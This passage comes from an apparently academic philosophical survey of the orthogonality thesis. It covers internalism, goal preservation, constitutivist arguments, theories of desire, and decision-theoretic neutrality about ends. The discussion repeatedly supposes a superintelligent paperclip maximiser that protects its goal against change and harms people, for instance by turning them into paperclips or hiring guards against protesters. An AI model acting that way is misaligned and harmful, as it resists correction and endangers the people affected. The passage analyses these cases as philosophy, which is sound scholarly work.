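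The standard argument against strong internalism appeals to "amoralists", people who understand morality very well in theory, and may be good at giving ethical advice, but are not motivated by their own moral verdicts. Psychopaths might be real examples. According to Dung, strong internalists usually allow that there are such people but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. On this view, when an amoral professor of ethics says that lying is wrong, she may mean only that other people call it wrong, or she may lack real competence with the word "wrong".

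Strong internalism is compatible with a superintelligence declaring killing to be wrong and then, without hesitation, turning all humans into paperclips. It implies that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will happen inside a mind that becomes very good at ethics.

A critic could reply that the unmoved machine has failed to understand something, and that this is a lack of intelligence. Perhaps nobody fully grasps what is wrong with killing until she is moved not to kill. But even if the machine does lack this understanding, the lack makes no difference to what it can predict, plan or say, so it is not a failure in the skills that Bostrom means by intelligence.

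The same problem affects premises 2 and 3 together, because "recognising" that a goal is defective can mean two things. If it means being able to work out the correct verdict and give the reasons for it, a superintelligent agent would plausibly recognise the defect, but it is doubtful that this would have to motivate the agent. If it means making a judgement that counts as genuine only if it motivates, premise 3 is true by definition, but it is doubtful that intelligence is enough for premise 2. The bridging argument needs one meaning of "recognise" that makes both premises true, and internalism does not provide it.

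### What metaethicists believe

Dung reports that Häggström's conditions are fairly popular among metaethicists, who study the nature of moral judgement. His figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers and include both respondents who accepted a view and those who leaned towards it.

| Question | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
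| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

Multiplying the two "yes" figures, 0.6535 × 0.4118, would give the share of metaethicists who accept both views, about 27 per cent, only if realists were exactly as likely as everyone else to be internalists. Dung thinks that realists are clearly more likely to be externalists. This is understandable, because it is easier to explain why moral judgements motivate people if they express feelings than if they report facts, since most facts do not move people.

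If the same people answered both questions, the share of metaethicists who accept both views could be anywhere from 6.53 per cent (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) to 41.18 per cent.

Even the correct figure would not show how many philosophers accept the Tall Order. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, although Dung says that scepticism plays only a minor role in current debates. The figures also do not separate strong internalists from conditional ones, and they would be consistent with hardly any internalists believing that moral knowledge compels every intelligent agent to act. Finally, the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

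### Instrumental reasons to keep a goal

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often argue, as Häggström does, that a superintelligent agent would want to keep its goal because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so the change would be bad by the standard of his present goal.

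In the version of the argument in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an agent purely fixated on maximising its utility function, which gives each outcome a score, will never choose an action that it predicts would alter the function. "Never" is too strong, because Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes up more storage than it is likely to be worth. Or it might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

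In the first two cases the agent changes its goal because the change is useful, without asking whether the old goal was worthwhile. An agent that wanted to have only worthwhile goals would ask that, but such an agent never had paperclips as its only final goal.

The argument from present goals has a gap as a reply to premise 3. It assumes, as Dung states clearly, that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. This assumption resembles Hume's claim about motivation, and anyone who accepts premise 3 rejects it. If judging a goal worthless can create a new motive, the agent may change even though its old goal gives it no reason to. The defender can avoid this difficulty by claiming only that somebody could build a superintelligent agent of which the assumption is true.

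Another gap concerns changes that nobody chooses. When Hume learns that the fruit he longs for tastes bad, he stops wanting it without comparing a future with the longing to a future without it. If the judgement that paperclips are worthless worked the same way, the maximiser could lose its goal without deciding to drop it. It could try to prevent the change by not thinking about the matter, but only if it saw the danger in time.

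Humans seem to change their final goals after reflection, and Dung offers two replies to those who expect machines to do the same. The first is that human final goals are really basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise, so humans and superintelligences would not differ in this respect. This reply is not very convincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and people who lose their religion may give up something they had valued for its own sake for decades. The second is that humans and machines may differ, because many AI systems get their goals through a process independent of their reasoning, which may not be true of humans. This reply is more promising, though it concerns how people currently build machines rather than reasoning itself.

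### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality alone never requires an agent to preserve a goal. They call it "means-rationality", which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and distinguish it from "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan, Ward and Semler, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints that day but does not press the button, so on the second day she no longer has the goal and leaves the wall unfinished. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

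This fits a common account of what means-rationality requires. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* defends the view that a person must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that someone who violates this requirement can comply by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. The last seems less rational than the other two. So a man who wants to be a concert pianist but cannot bring himself to practise is no longer incoherent once he gives up the ambition.

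The obvious objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows that there will be none unless she presses it. Way's requirement would have allowed her to drop the goal then, but it forbids keeping the goal while declining a necessary means to it, as she did.

Southan, Ward and Semler reply that the case is special because the means is the goal itself. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal when the resulting failure comes. But an agent can be irrational before a failure, even if it will no longer have the goal when the failure comes. Suppose a father wants his children to have money after his death, and knows that they will have none unless he buys life insurance. If he doesn't buy it, the failure will come when he is dead and has no goals, but he still seems to be neglecting a means to something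 he wants now. The same seems true of Marian, so the objection looks stronger than the reply.

The dispute partly depends on what it is to have a goal. Let V<sub>t</sub>(s) be the value an agent's goal at time t gives to a state of the world s, and suppose the agent decides at time 0. It could choose the action that leads to the highest total of V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) over all future times t, judging the whole future by the goal it has now. An agent that works this way and wants paperclips will nearly always protect its goal. Or it could maximise the total of V<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>), judging each moment by the goal it will have then. This agent would gain by adopting a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Southan, Ward and Semler do not claim that rational agents work in the second way, and their argument is not a prediction that any agent will change its goal. But an agent that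 works in the first way appears to be possible, and the orthogonality thesis requires only that such an agent be possible.

If they are right, though, Premise 4 would be somewhat easier for a critic of the thesis to defend. Means-rationality would not require the maximiser to protect its goal, so even a fairly weak motive to drop the goal might prevail.

But the critic would still have to explain where the motive comes from. Means-rationality would permit the maximiser to replace its goal of making paperclips with relieving suffering, but it would equally permit making staples or having no goal at all. Only ends-rationality would favour relieving suffering over making staples, and a maximiser can be excellent at finding means without choosing its ends on the basis of reasons.

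## Whether the nature of agency rules out some ends

If responding to reasons about ends is part of what makes something an agent, there might be no possible agent that is very good at finding means but never chooses its ends for reasons. This matters for premise 5 of the bridging argument, that premises 2 to 4 hold for every possible agent of sufficient intelligence. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can usually reject premise 5 by describing one unusual machine that sees nothing wrong with its goal, or sees what is wrong with it and does not care. This reply fails if such a machine could not be an agent, or could not really have that goal.

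An agent can breach most norms, so a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible even though reason forbids it. But some standards, which philosophers call constitutive, also determine what a thing is. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but a pile of bricks that could never shelter anyone is not a house. If there is a constitutive standard for ends, a bad enough end may be impossible as well as irrational. Some philosophers look for this standard in the nature of agency, and others in what it takes to have a desire.

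### Gewirth's argument from action

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept a moral principle or contradict themselves. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applies the argument to AI. Each agent is supposed to go through its main steps from its own point of view:

1. I do something voluntarily for a purpose.
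2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for any purpose.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which others ought to respect.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so other such agents have it too.
7. So every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

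The resulting rule, which Gewirth calls the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those they affect as well as their own. The argument does not start from any moral assumption, and a paperclip maximiser that can reason about its actions would apparently have to accept step 1.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis already accept something like step 3, which, as Kornai points out, resembles Bostrom's view that agents with very different ends would seek many of the same means. The step from 4 to 5 is harder. A maximiser needs electricity and will defend its power station, but it need not think that anyone who cuts its power has wronged it. Gewirth would answer that an agent that denies having the right must accept that others may take away what it needs in order to act, and that it cannot accept this while regarding those things as necessary.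 But a chess player may need her queen, and do all she can to protect it, while accepting that her opponent may capture it. An agent needs freedom more than the player needs her queen, since it needs freedom for every purpose, but this greater need does not give it a right to freedom.

Kornai knows that many philosophers reject the argument and proposes replacing the debate with a formal proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller later encoded and analysed the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a computer system for writing and checking proofs (*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, 2018). Such a system can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a maximiser that rejects a premise can accept that the proof is valid and still reject the conclusion.

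Kornai thinks, however, that if the argument is sound, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for every AI able to understand it. He compares it with the proof that nobody can square the circle (construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass). No AI can do this, whatever its values or intelligence, and Kornai hopes to bind AI to ethical principles in the same way.

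Kornai's comparison between Gewirth's proof and the proof that no agent can square a circle does not support his conclusion. An agent can still try to square a circle, and Kornai's own example is an AI with that goal. Gewirth's proof would show that an agent that enslaves others contradicts itself, but not that enslaving them is impossible or even difficult.

Kornai largely concedes this. He says the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that we constantly see agents contradict themselves and carry on. A contradiction about rights need not affect a superintelligent agent's beliefs about iron, though a critic might expect such an agent to be more consistent than people are. Widespread inconsistency would certainly ruin its planning, but engineers can already design systems that keep working when some of their data are inconsistent, as Kornai notes.

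Kornai suggests that more advanced AIs might restrain the offenders. To support this, he would like a further theorem showing that any system of logic that can prove more than a system containing Gewirth's argument must also prove that argument. The best reasoners would then all be able to prove the principle, though they might not follow it. Kornai describes this part of his proposal as speculative.

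A maximiser might also fall outside the argument. Kornai says that a machine with a compulsion too strong for it to override is an instrument, and that its creator is responsible for what it does. A machine with an unalterable goal of making paperclips may be such an instrument. In a set of lecture slides, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) uses "players" for beings that admit they can set their own goals, and says that by declaring themselves they submit to Gewirth's principle. A maximiser might never make that declaration.

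Even if every agent had to obey the principle, it would rule out few final goals, only those that an agent cannot pursue without violating someone's rights, such as enslaving everybody. The principle limits how agents treat one another, so a machine could obey it while making paperclips out of uninhabited asteroids. To rule out paperclips as a final goal, Gewirth would need a standard for judging purposes themselves, but in step 2 he lets each agent decide which purposes are good. The limit on conduct would be enough for Kornai, who mainly wants to stop AI from destroying humanity. But it would protect people only if the machine recognised them as agents with purposes, and Kornai admits that it might not.

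### Good agents and bad agents

Korsgaard's 1986 requirement that reasons be able to move rational people allowed for agents who are not rational. Her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) goes further, arguing that a movement is an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole, not merely from some impulse in her. An agent has to make herself into a whole by acting on principles, and Korsgaard thinks these include the principles of morality. Someone who acts badly is therefore failing at something she must be trying to do to act at all.

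Korsgaard accepts that bad actions happen and explains them as defective actions, much as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. She also discusses Plato's tyrannical person, whose whole life serves a single obsession. A paperclip maximiser is rather like this person. According to Korsgaard, the tyrant does not truly govern himself, but he may still pursue his obsession very effectively.

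A constitutive standard can therefore be too lenient or too strict for a critic's purposes. If meeting the standard to a small degree is enough for agency, a paperclip maximiser probably qualifies, since it has a stable purpose and acts on it consistently. If agency requires meeting the standard fully, the maximiser is not an agent, but neither is a swindler or anyone else who acts badly. A critic needs a threshold that human wrongdoers reach and the maximiser does not. Unity does not provide one, because most people's purposes are far less unified than the maximiser's.

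Michael Smith has tried to derive moral desires from agency in a different way. His *The Magic of Constitutivism* defines constitutivism as the view that we can derive an account of reasons for action from abstract premises about action and agency. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, begins with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals without getting caught. Smith thinks "agent" is such a kind. Agents act on their beliefs to get what they want, so a good agent is good at knowing the world and at satisfying its desires. An ideal agent has and exercises both capacities fully, in a wide range of possible circumstances.

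According to Hume, an ideal agent could want anything. Smith argues that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose a man wants to believe that he sings well. If he fully exercises his capacity to satisfy his desires, he will believe it whether or not it is true, but if he fully exercises his capacity for knowledge, his belief will depend on whether he actually does. To resolve this, Smith proposes that ideal agents also desire not to interfere with their own pursuit of knowledge, and that this desire overrides the wish to believe something comforting.

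He then extends the solution to the agent's future capacities. An agent that will ruin its capacities tomorrow is not ideal today, so an ideal agent also wants to preserve them and leave itself free to use them. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary to stop at the agent's own capacities, so he concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the capacities for gaining knowledge and satisfying desires, and want not to interfere when others use them. An ideal agent could still want paperclips, but only when making them was compatible with these stronger desires.

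The extension to other agents is the most doubtful part of Smith's argument. The man's wish to believe that he sings well conflicts with his own search for knowledge, but he can wish for his rivals to remain ignorant without conflict. The paperclip maximiser lacks even the conflict that starts the argument. It has no wish to believe anything in particular about iron, because it makes the most paperclips when its beliefs are true. Smith could reply that a different desire would cause a conflict in other possible circumstances, and that an ideal agent must be prepared for those too. But an agent can be superintelligent without being prepared for desires it will never have.

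Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives another reason for including other agents. An agent can fail to do what it has most reason to do because others get in its way, so its success is more secure in a world where all agents want to help one another and not interfere. Otherwise, its desires must happen to fit with those of other agents, or it must be isolated from them or powerful enough to dominate them. Smith thinks success that depends on such conditions is too fragile for an ideal agent. However, a superintelligent machine might well be powerful enough to dominate everyone else, which is what people fear.

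In the same article, Smith rejects part of his case in *The Moral Problem*, where he had hoped that people who reasoned well enough about ethics would converge on the same desires. He now imagines two excellent philosophers who study each other's arguments and each reach a coherent position, one utilitarian and the other not. Smith could not say which of them began from credible premises without assuming that he already knew what is desirable. He still thinks that ideal agents share certain desires, but he now bases this claim on the nature of agency.

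Smith argues that ideal agents desire to help and not to interfere, but he does not claim that all agents do. He counts anything as an agent if its behaviour is complex enough for people to explain it by desires and beliefs about means. On this view, human infants, kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks are all agents, and perhaps some insects are too. A great white shark does not want everyone to be helped. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would also be an agent, with great skill and some serious faults. Smith's standard therefore counts against a very large number of ends, but agents can still have them.

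### Enoch's shmagents

The best-known objection to constitutivism is that a capable being might not qualify as an agent and not care. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever is supposed to make something an agent. If a philosopher tells it that it cannot perform actions unless it aims to unify itself, as Korsgaard thinks agents must, the shmagent can reply that it is happy to be a shmagent. Enoch concludes that constitutivists must first show that there is a reason to be an agent, and that they cannot derive this reason from the nature of agency alone.

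Some constitutivists answer that nobody can ask for a reason to be an agent without already being one, because asking for reasons is something that agents do. This may be a good reply to a person who raises the question, but it does not stop a paperclip maximiser, which can keep building factories without asking for a reason to be an agent.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* gives another answer, that the nature of agency can give agents authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. This seems right. A rule can apply to doctors because they are doctors, even though nobody had to study medicine. But the answer concerns which beings have reasons, and it does not show that shmagents are impossible. If a superintelligent shmagent could exist, it would be as dangerous as an agent with the same skills.

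In a later chapter, *Constitutivism*, Enoch says that Smith's theory would be better placed to answer such objections if Smith is right. Smith defines an agent so broadly that few capable beings could fall outside the definition, but this also makes it easier for a paperclip maximiser to count as an agent.

### Desires that make no sense

If a desire must meet some standard to count as a desire at all, that could limit an agent's possible goals more directly. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together. The interpreter can do this only by assuming that the person is mostly consistent, mostly right about the world and mostly drawn to things the interpreter considers worth wanting. On Davidson's view, a creature that no such interpretation fits has no beliefs or desires at all, rather than bizarre ones.

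David Lewis gives a related account in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He starts from the fact that the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire. Suppose a machine can build either a factory or a park, and builds the factory. Perhaps it values only paperclips, and expects 1,000 from the factory and none from the park. Or perhaps it values only human happiness, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the factory will make people happy and a 10 per cent chance that the park will.

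Lewis thinks that what a creature believes and desires depends partly on which interpretation makes it reasonable, given the life it has led. On his view, some interpretations are therefore bad even though they fit the creature's behaviour perfectly. A reasonable creature can still be wrong, since a deceived person can reasonably hold false beliefs.

Lewis illustrates what such an interpretation should avoid with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants the mud, but not for anything. Listeners would try to find out what he sees in it. He might enjoy the mud, regard it as a symbol, or like having something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion, it becomes hard to understand what he means by saying he wants it.

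Rawls's grass-counter passes Anscombe's test because he enjoys counting. A paperclip maximiser that feels no pleasure and sees nothing attractive about paperclips seems to fail it. If the test is a condition on having a desire, no machine, however intelligent, can want paperclips in this way. Philosophical assessment of an end would then limit which goals an agent can have, and a critic of the orthogonality thesis would not need to show that the machine would discover its mistake and change its goal.

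Lewis's own standard is less strict. He treats it as a presumption that other evidence can outweigh, and he uses it mainly to exclude contrived desires, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants to live for an even number of weeks. A desire for paperclips is much simpler. It might also be reasonable to attribute that desire to a machine if engineers had rewarded it only for paperclips throughout its training.

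Great intelligence also makes it harder to explain the machine's behaviour by a more reasonable desire. Suppose people protest against the factory, and the machine, having predicted this, has already hired guards. Someone who thinks it values only human happiness must suppose it believes the protesters are secretly delighted. As the machine does more harm, this interpretation requires more and stranger false beliefs. But a machine that predicts people extremely well is unlikely to be so wrong about whether they are happy. If we instead interpret it as wanting paperclips, its desire is odd but its beliefs are sensible.

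To rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, then, a critic needs a standard closer to Anscombe's, on which nobody can want something for its own sake without seeing anything good about it. Such a standard would exclude a vast number of possible goals, since an agent could pointlessly collect almost any kind of object. It would not exclude revenge, conquest or cruelty for pleasure, because people can understand what someone might see in these. So even this strict standard would leave many dangerous goals that a superintelligent agent could have.

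### Redescribing the machine

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can object to these theories, as to Wright and Sparks's definition of intelligence, that they change what people may call the machine but not what it does. Arbital gives the example of a machine capable of building Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would surround a star to capture its energy. It would be just as powerful whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

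Arbital applies the same point to what it calls "universalist moral internalism", the view that, by definition, what is right motivates anyone who understands it. As with the strong internalism that Dung considers, someone who holds this view can say that a paperclip maximiser does not truly understand what is right, but this does not make the machine less capable. The claim that any such machine must be less capable in practice would be a real objection to the thesis, but no definition of rightness or intelligence could establish it.

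A case that Arbital uses to explain the thesis can serve as a test for a real lack of capability. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make huge numbers of them. According to the strong form of the thesis, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them, without any twist or defect in its mind. The strong form would be false if Korsgaard or Smith could show that this agent must plan worse than someone working for the money. Showing only that it is less unified or less ideal would not be enough.

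This reply works well as a defence of the concern about powerful AI, since a machine that turns people into paperclips is just as dangerous if it has no genuine desires. But it is less clear that the reply saves the thesis as Bostrom words it, because his claim is about agents and their final goals. If nothing can count as having paperclips as a final goal, that combination of intelligence and goal is impossible, even if a machine could behave just as a paperclip maximiser would.

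A defender of the thesis can answer that "agent" and "final goal" never had such demanding meanings in it. A paperclip maximiser has a goal by Armstrong's informal test, whether or not it finds anything attractive about paperclips. This reading is reasonable, since people who worry about AI want to know what outcomes a machine would bring about. But "goal" then has a less demanding sense than Anscombe or Davidson would accept for human desires.

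If a defender insists on the richer sense of "goal", the thesis does depend on the claim that reason does not make most ends unintelligible. But this is much weaker than Hume's claim that no end is rationally better or worse than another. Parfit's future-Tuesday hedonist, for example, has a preference that Parfit thinks irrational but that readers can understand.

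## What neutrality about ends in economics and decision theory shows

Economists study how people pursue their ends, not whether those ends are worth pursuing. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen, take the same approach. Their theories of rational choice apply equally to an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants to save lives. This neutrality can seem to support Hume's claim about ends and to show that neither aim is more rational than the other, which would make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser just another rational agent.

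### Robbins on economics and ends

The British economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known statement of this neutrality in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He rejected the common definition of economics as the study of the causes of material welfare. He argued that economists explain an orchestra's wages in the same way as a sewage collector's, although music has little to do with material welfare. Robbins thought that economists study how people use scarce means that have alternative uses, whatever their ends.

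Robbins illustrates this with a community of sybarites who care only about gross physical pleasures. A preacher like Savonarola, the fifteenth-century friar who denounced luxury in Florence, converts them all to asceticism. The rent of vineyards then falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can explain the prices before and after the conversion with the same theory, without having to decide which way of life is better.

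Robbins applies the same principle to policy. He believed that a minimum wage above the market level causes unemployment. If a society knows this and thinks the result is worth the unemployment, he says, economists cannot call the policy uneconomical, because economics is "neutral as between ends". But he adds that economists, as private individuals, may think that such a society is sacrificing real happiness for a "false end". This would be inconsistent if he meant that no end can be mistaken. He also compares economists with botanists, who may have opinions about how to lay out a garden even though botany is not a theory of beauty.

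### Three claims about neutrality

People who call economics neutral about ends may have any of three claims in mind:

- Economists, in their professional work, do not assess ends.
- In economic theory, "rational" means only "consistent".
- Reason cannot assess ends.

The claim that economists do not assess ends describes a division of labour, and it differs from the claim that reason cannot assess ends. A mapmaker can show the roads to a town without advising anyone to visit it, and travellers may still have good or bad reasons for going there.

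Robbins added a section to the second edition of his essay (1935) that separates several meanings of "rational". If the word means ethically appropriate, he says, economists do not assume that people are rational. If it means consistent, they sometimes do, for example when they assume that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it means merely purposive, all the behaviour that economists study is rational to some degree. In the first edition, Robbins had instead called a choice rational if it was made with full awareness of the alternatives. An economist who chooses one of these meanings for a theory has not shown that the others are empty.

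According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, economists regard the man who counts blades of grass as "just as rational as anyone else". This is true if it means that his preferences are as consistent as other people's. It can easily be misread to mean that economists have examined his desire and found nothing wrong with it, but economists do not assess motivations.

Robbins sometimes comes close to Hume's claim. When people disagree about ends, he writes, it is a case of "thy blood or mine" or of live and let live. He imagines a committee of Jeremy Bentham, the Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on whether it is moral to charge interest, but all of them, except perhaps Lenin, might agree on what would happen if the state regulated the rate.

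Robbins argues that the two questions should be treated differently because only one can be tested. Economists can ask people how much pork they would buy at various prices, or watch them in the market. Robbins cannot conceive of any similar way to verify that it is wrong to value pork. This is a reason to doubt that there could be an observational science of ends. To reach Hume's claim, we would also have to assume that reason can settle only what observation can settle. Mathematics makes that assumption hard to defend, since nobody discovered by observation that there are infinitely many primes.

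Robbins does not defend the assumption. He contrasts science with the "more disputable" area of moral and political philosophy, and explains in his preface that he avoided philosophical refinements because he claims no professional competence in them. A follower of Hume therefore cannot cite the neutrality of economics as independent evidence for Hume's view. They would have to add a philosophical theory about what reason can do, and their conclusion would rest entirely on that theory.

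### The utility theorem

Decision theory can seem to be better evidence, because decision theorists do make claims about what is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the subject a "minimal account of rationality" that covers how an agent's attitudes should fit together.

Its most famous result is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are gambles that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

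1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
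4. **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles yield the same thing otherwise.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In the LessWrong entry *VNM Theorem*, abramdemski sums this up as rational decision making being "best-average-case decision making".

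The utility function is unique up to positive linear rescaling, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. If *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Similarly, the same temperature has one number in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

Suppose a machine can either have 100 paperclips for certain or take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of 300 and a 50 per cent chance of none. If its utility is the number of paperclips, the certain option has a utility of 100. The gamble has an expected utility of (0.5 × 300) + (0.5 × 0) = 150, so the machine takes the gamble. Doubling every utility and adding 5 does not change the choice, because the certain option then scores 205 and the gamble 305.

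Suppose a rescue team can either save 100 people for certain or take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of saving 300 and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. If the team's utility is the number of lives saved, the gamble again has an expected utility of 150, compared with 100 for the certain rescue, so the team gambles.

The axioms do not require either agent to think this way. An agent's utility could be the square root of the number of lives saved. The certain option would then score 10 and the gamble about 8.7, so the agent would save the 100. Many people would find this choice more sensible, but both agents satisfy the axioms.

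The calculation is the same for paperclips and for lives because the axioms do not depend on what the outcomes are. This does not show that the two aims are equally reasonable, since the rules of addition are also the same for counting murders and birthday presents. The shared score of 150 does not show that the two gambles are equally valuable either. We could multiply all the machine's utilities by a million and describe its preferences just as well, so we cannot use the numbers to compare one agent's aims with another's.

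### The same neutrality about beliefs

Decision theorists are also neutral about many beliefs. The "minimal account" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside the questions of which beliefs are reasonable and which desires are appropriate. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that in many versions of the theory, a probability measures how confident a particular agent is.

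A gambler has watched a coin land heads in about half of ten thousand tosses, yet he is 99 per cent confident that the next toss will land heads. If he is 1 per cent confident that it will not, and he bets accordingly, his beliefs and choices can be consistent, and he then breaks no rule of the minimal account. People conclude that he has ignored his evidence and that a fuller theory of rationality would include rules about evidence, but hardly anyone would conclude that reason cannot assess beliefs.

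A critic of Hume can say the same about desires. The fact that the minimal account permits a desire for paperclips does not show that a fuller theory would permit it too.

A follower of Hume might reply that the two cases differ because people broadly agree about how evidence should affect beliefs but not about which things are worth wanting. That may be a good argument, but it is an argument from disagreement and does not depend on expected utility theory.

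### What the theory allows us to infer

Neutral theories are useful because they apply to agents with very different ends. They support two kinds of inference about a machine:

- If the machine wants G and has certain beliefs, it will do A.
- Any consistent ranking of outcomes can serve as the starting point for such a prediction.

If a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and believes that a factory would produce more than a park would, we can predict that it will build the factory. Robbins similarly argues that a subsidy tends to increase the production of an article even if its producers care about many things besides money, as long as money matters to them somewhat. Bostrom relies on this kind of conditional reasoning when he argues that agents with very different ends would tend to seek many of the same resources.

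Three further conclusions do not follow:

- Reason has no bearing on whether G is worth wanting.
- An agent that wants G could exist.
- An agent that wants G is likely to exist.

The first would follow only if a minimal account of rationality were complete. The second is closer to the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't follow because a ranking can be consistent even if no agent could always act on it. For example, suppose there is one prize for every computer program, with a utility of 1 if the program would eventually stop and 0 if it would run for ever. Ranking lotteries over these prizes by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, so no computer could always work out which of two prizes ranks higher.

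Most of the goals that people worry about are much simpler than this one, but the example shows that a ranking can exist without an agent that holds it. Model B shows this in another way. In Model B, a law of nature prevents superhuman agents from having any final goal except making paperclips. Economists in that world could still correctly calculate what a superhuman agent would do if it wanted to relieve suffering, even though no such agent could exist there.

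An agent also does not need any intelligence to satisfy the axioms. An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies all four axioms, since it has no preferences that could conflict. Its utility function gives every outcome the same number. But the orthogonality thesis is about agents that are very good at prediction and planning, and we cannot infer from a theorem about consistent preferences which goals those agents could have.

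Estimating how likely a machine is to have a particular goal would require knowing how people will build and train machines, and the axioms contain no information about that.

### Describing an agent and building one

Armstrong distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive utility functions, which helps to separate a model of an agent from a claim about possible machines. A descriptive utility function is an abstract summary of preferences the agent has for other reasons. A prescriptive one is programmed into the agent, which acts on it.

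Suppose an economist studies a commuter who usually takes the train but switches to the bus when the train costs over two pounds more. The economist may represent this with a function in which the train is worth two pounds more than the bus. That number need not exist in the commuter's head. If the economist changes it to five pounds, the model becomes inaccurate, but the commuter's behaviour doesn't change.

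A machine with an installed function is different. If its program scores routes by this number and selects the best one, an engineer who changes two to five also changes what the machine does. Armstrong argues that the orthogonality thesis is "trivially true" of an AI built this way. The designer can replace one function with another because the machine plans, analyses data and calculates results in the same way whatever function it has.

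This argument is about designs and goes beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that a function can represent certain preferences but does not show that anyone can install that function in a planner. The argument also assumes that a planner built this way could be highly intelligent. A critic who accepts all five premises of the bridging argument would have to deny this assumption, or hold that a sufficiently intelligent machine would stop acting on a function it judged worthless. Armstrong also points out that many kinds of agent, including neural networks and humans, have no separate utility function to replace, so he gives other arguments for them.

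Confusing the two kinds of function can make the thesis look easier to prove than it is. Suppose a machine makes paperclips for ten years, then concludes that they are worthless and spends the rest of its existence relieving suffering. An economist could describe all of its behavior with a single function that assigns value to paperclips made in the first ten years and to the relief of suffering afterwards. In the descriptive sense, the machine would have had the same utility function all along. A defender of the thesis could not cite this as evidence that the machine's goal survived reflection, because the description would fit a machine that had changed its mind completely.

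If the machine had an installed function, an engineer could also check whether its program counted only paperclips throughout and whether the program still controlled what the machine did. The orthogonality thesis concerns facts of this kind, about what an agent pursues and how it came to pursue it.

### Maurice's holidays

The freedom to redescribe an agent's preferences also raises a problem for followers of Hume. Many of them accept that reason requires consistency, as in grade 2, but hold that any consistent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, whatever the agent wants for its own sake. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, calls this view moderate Humeanism.

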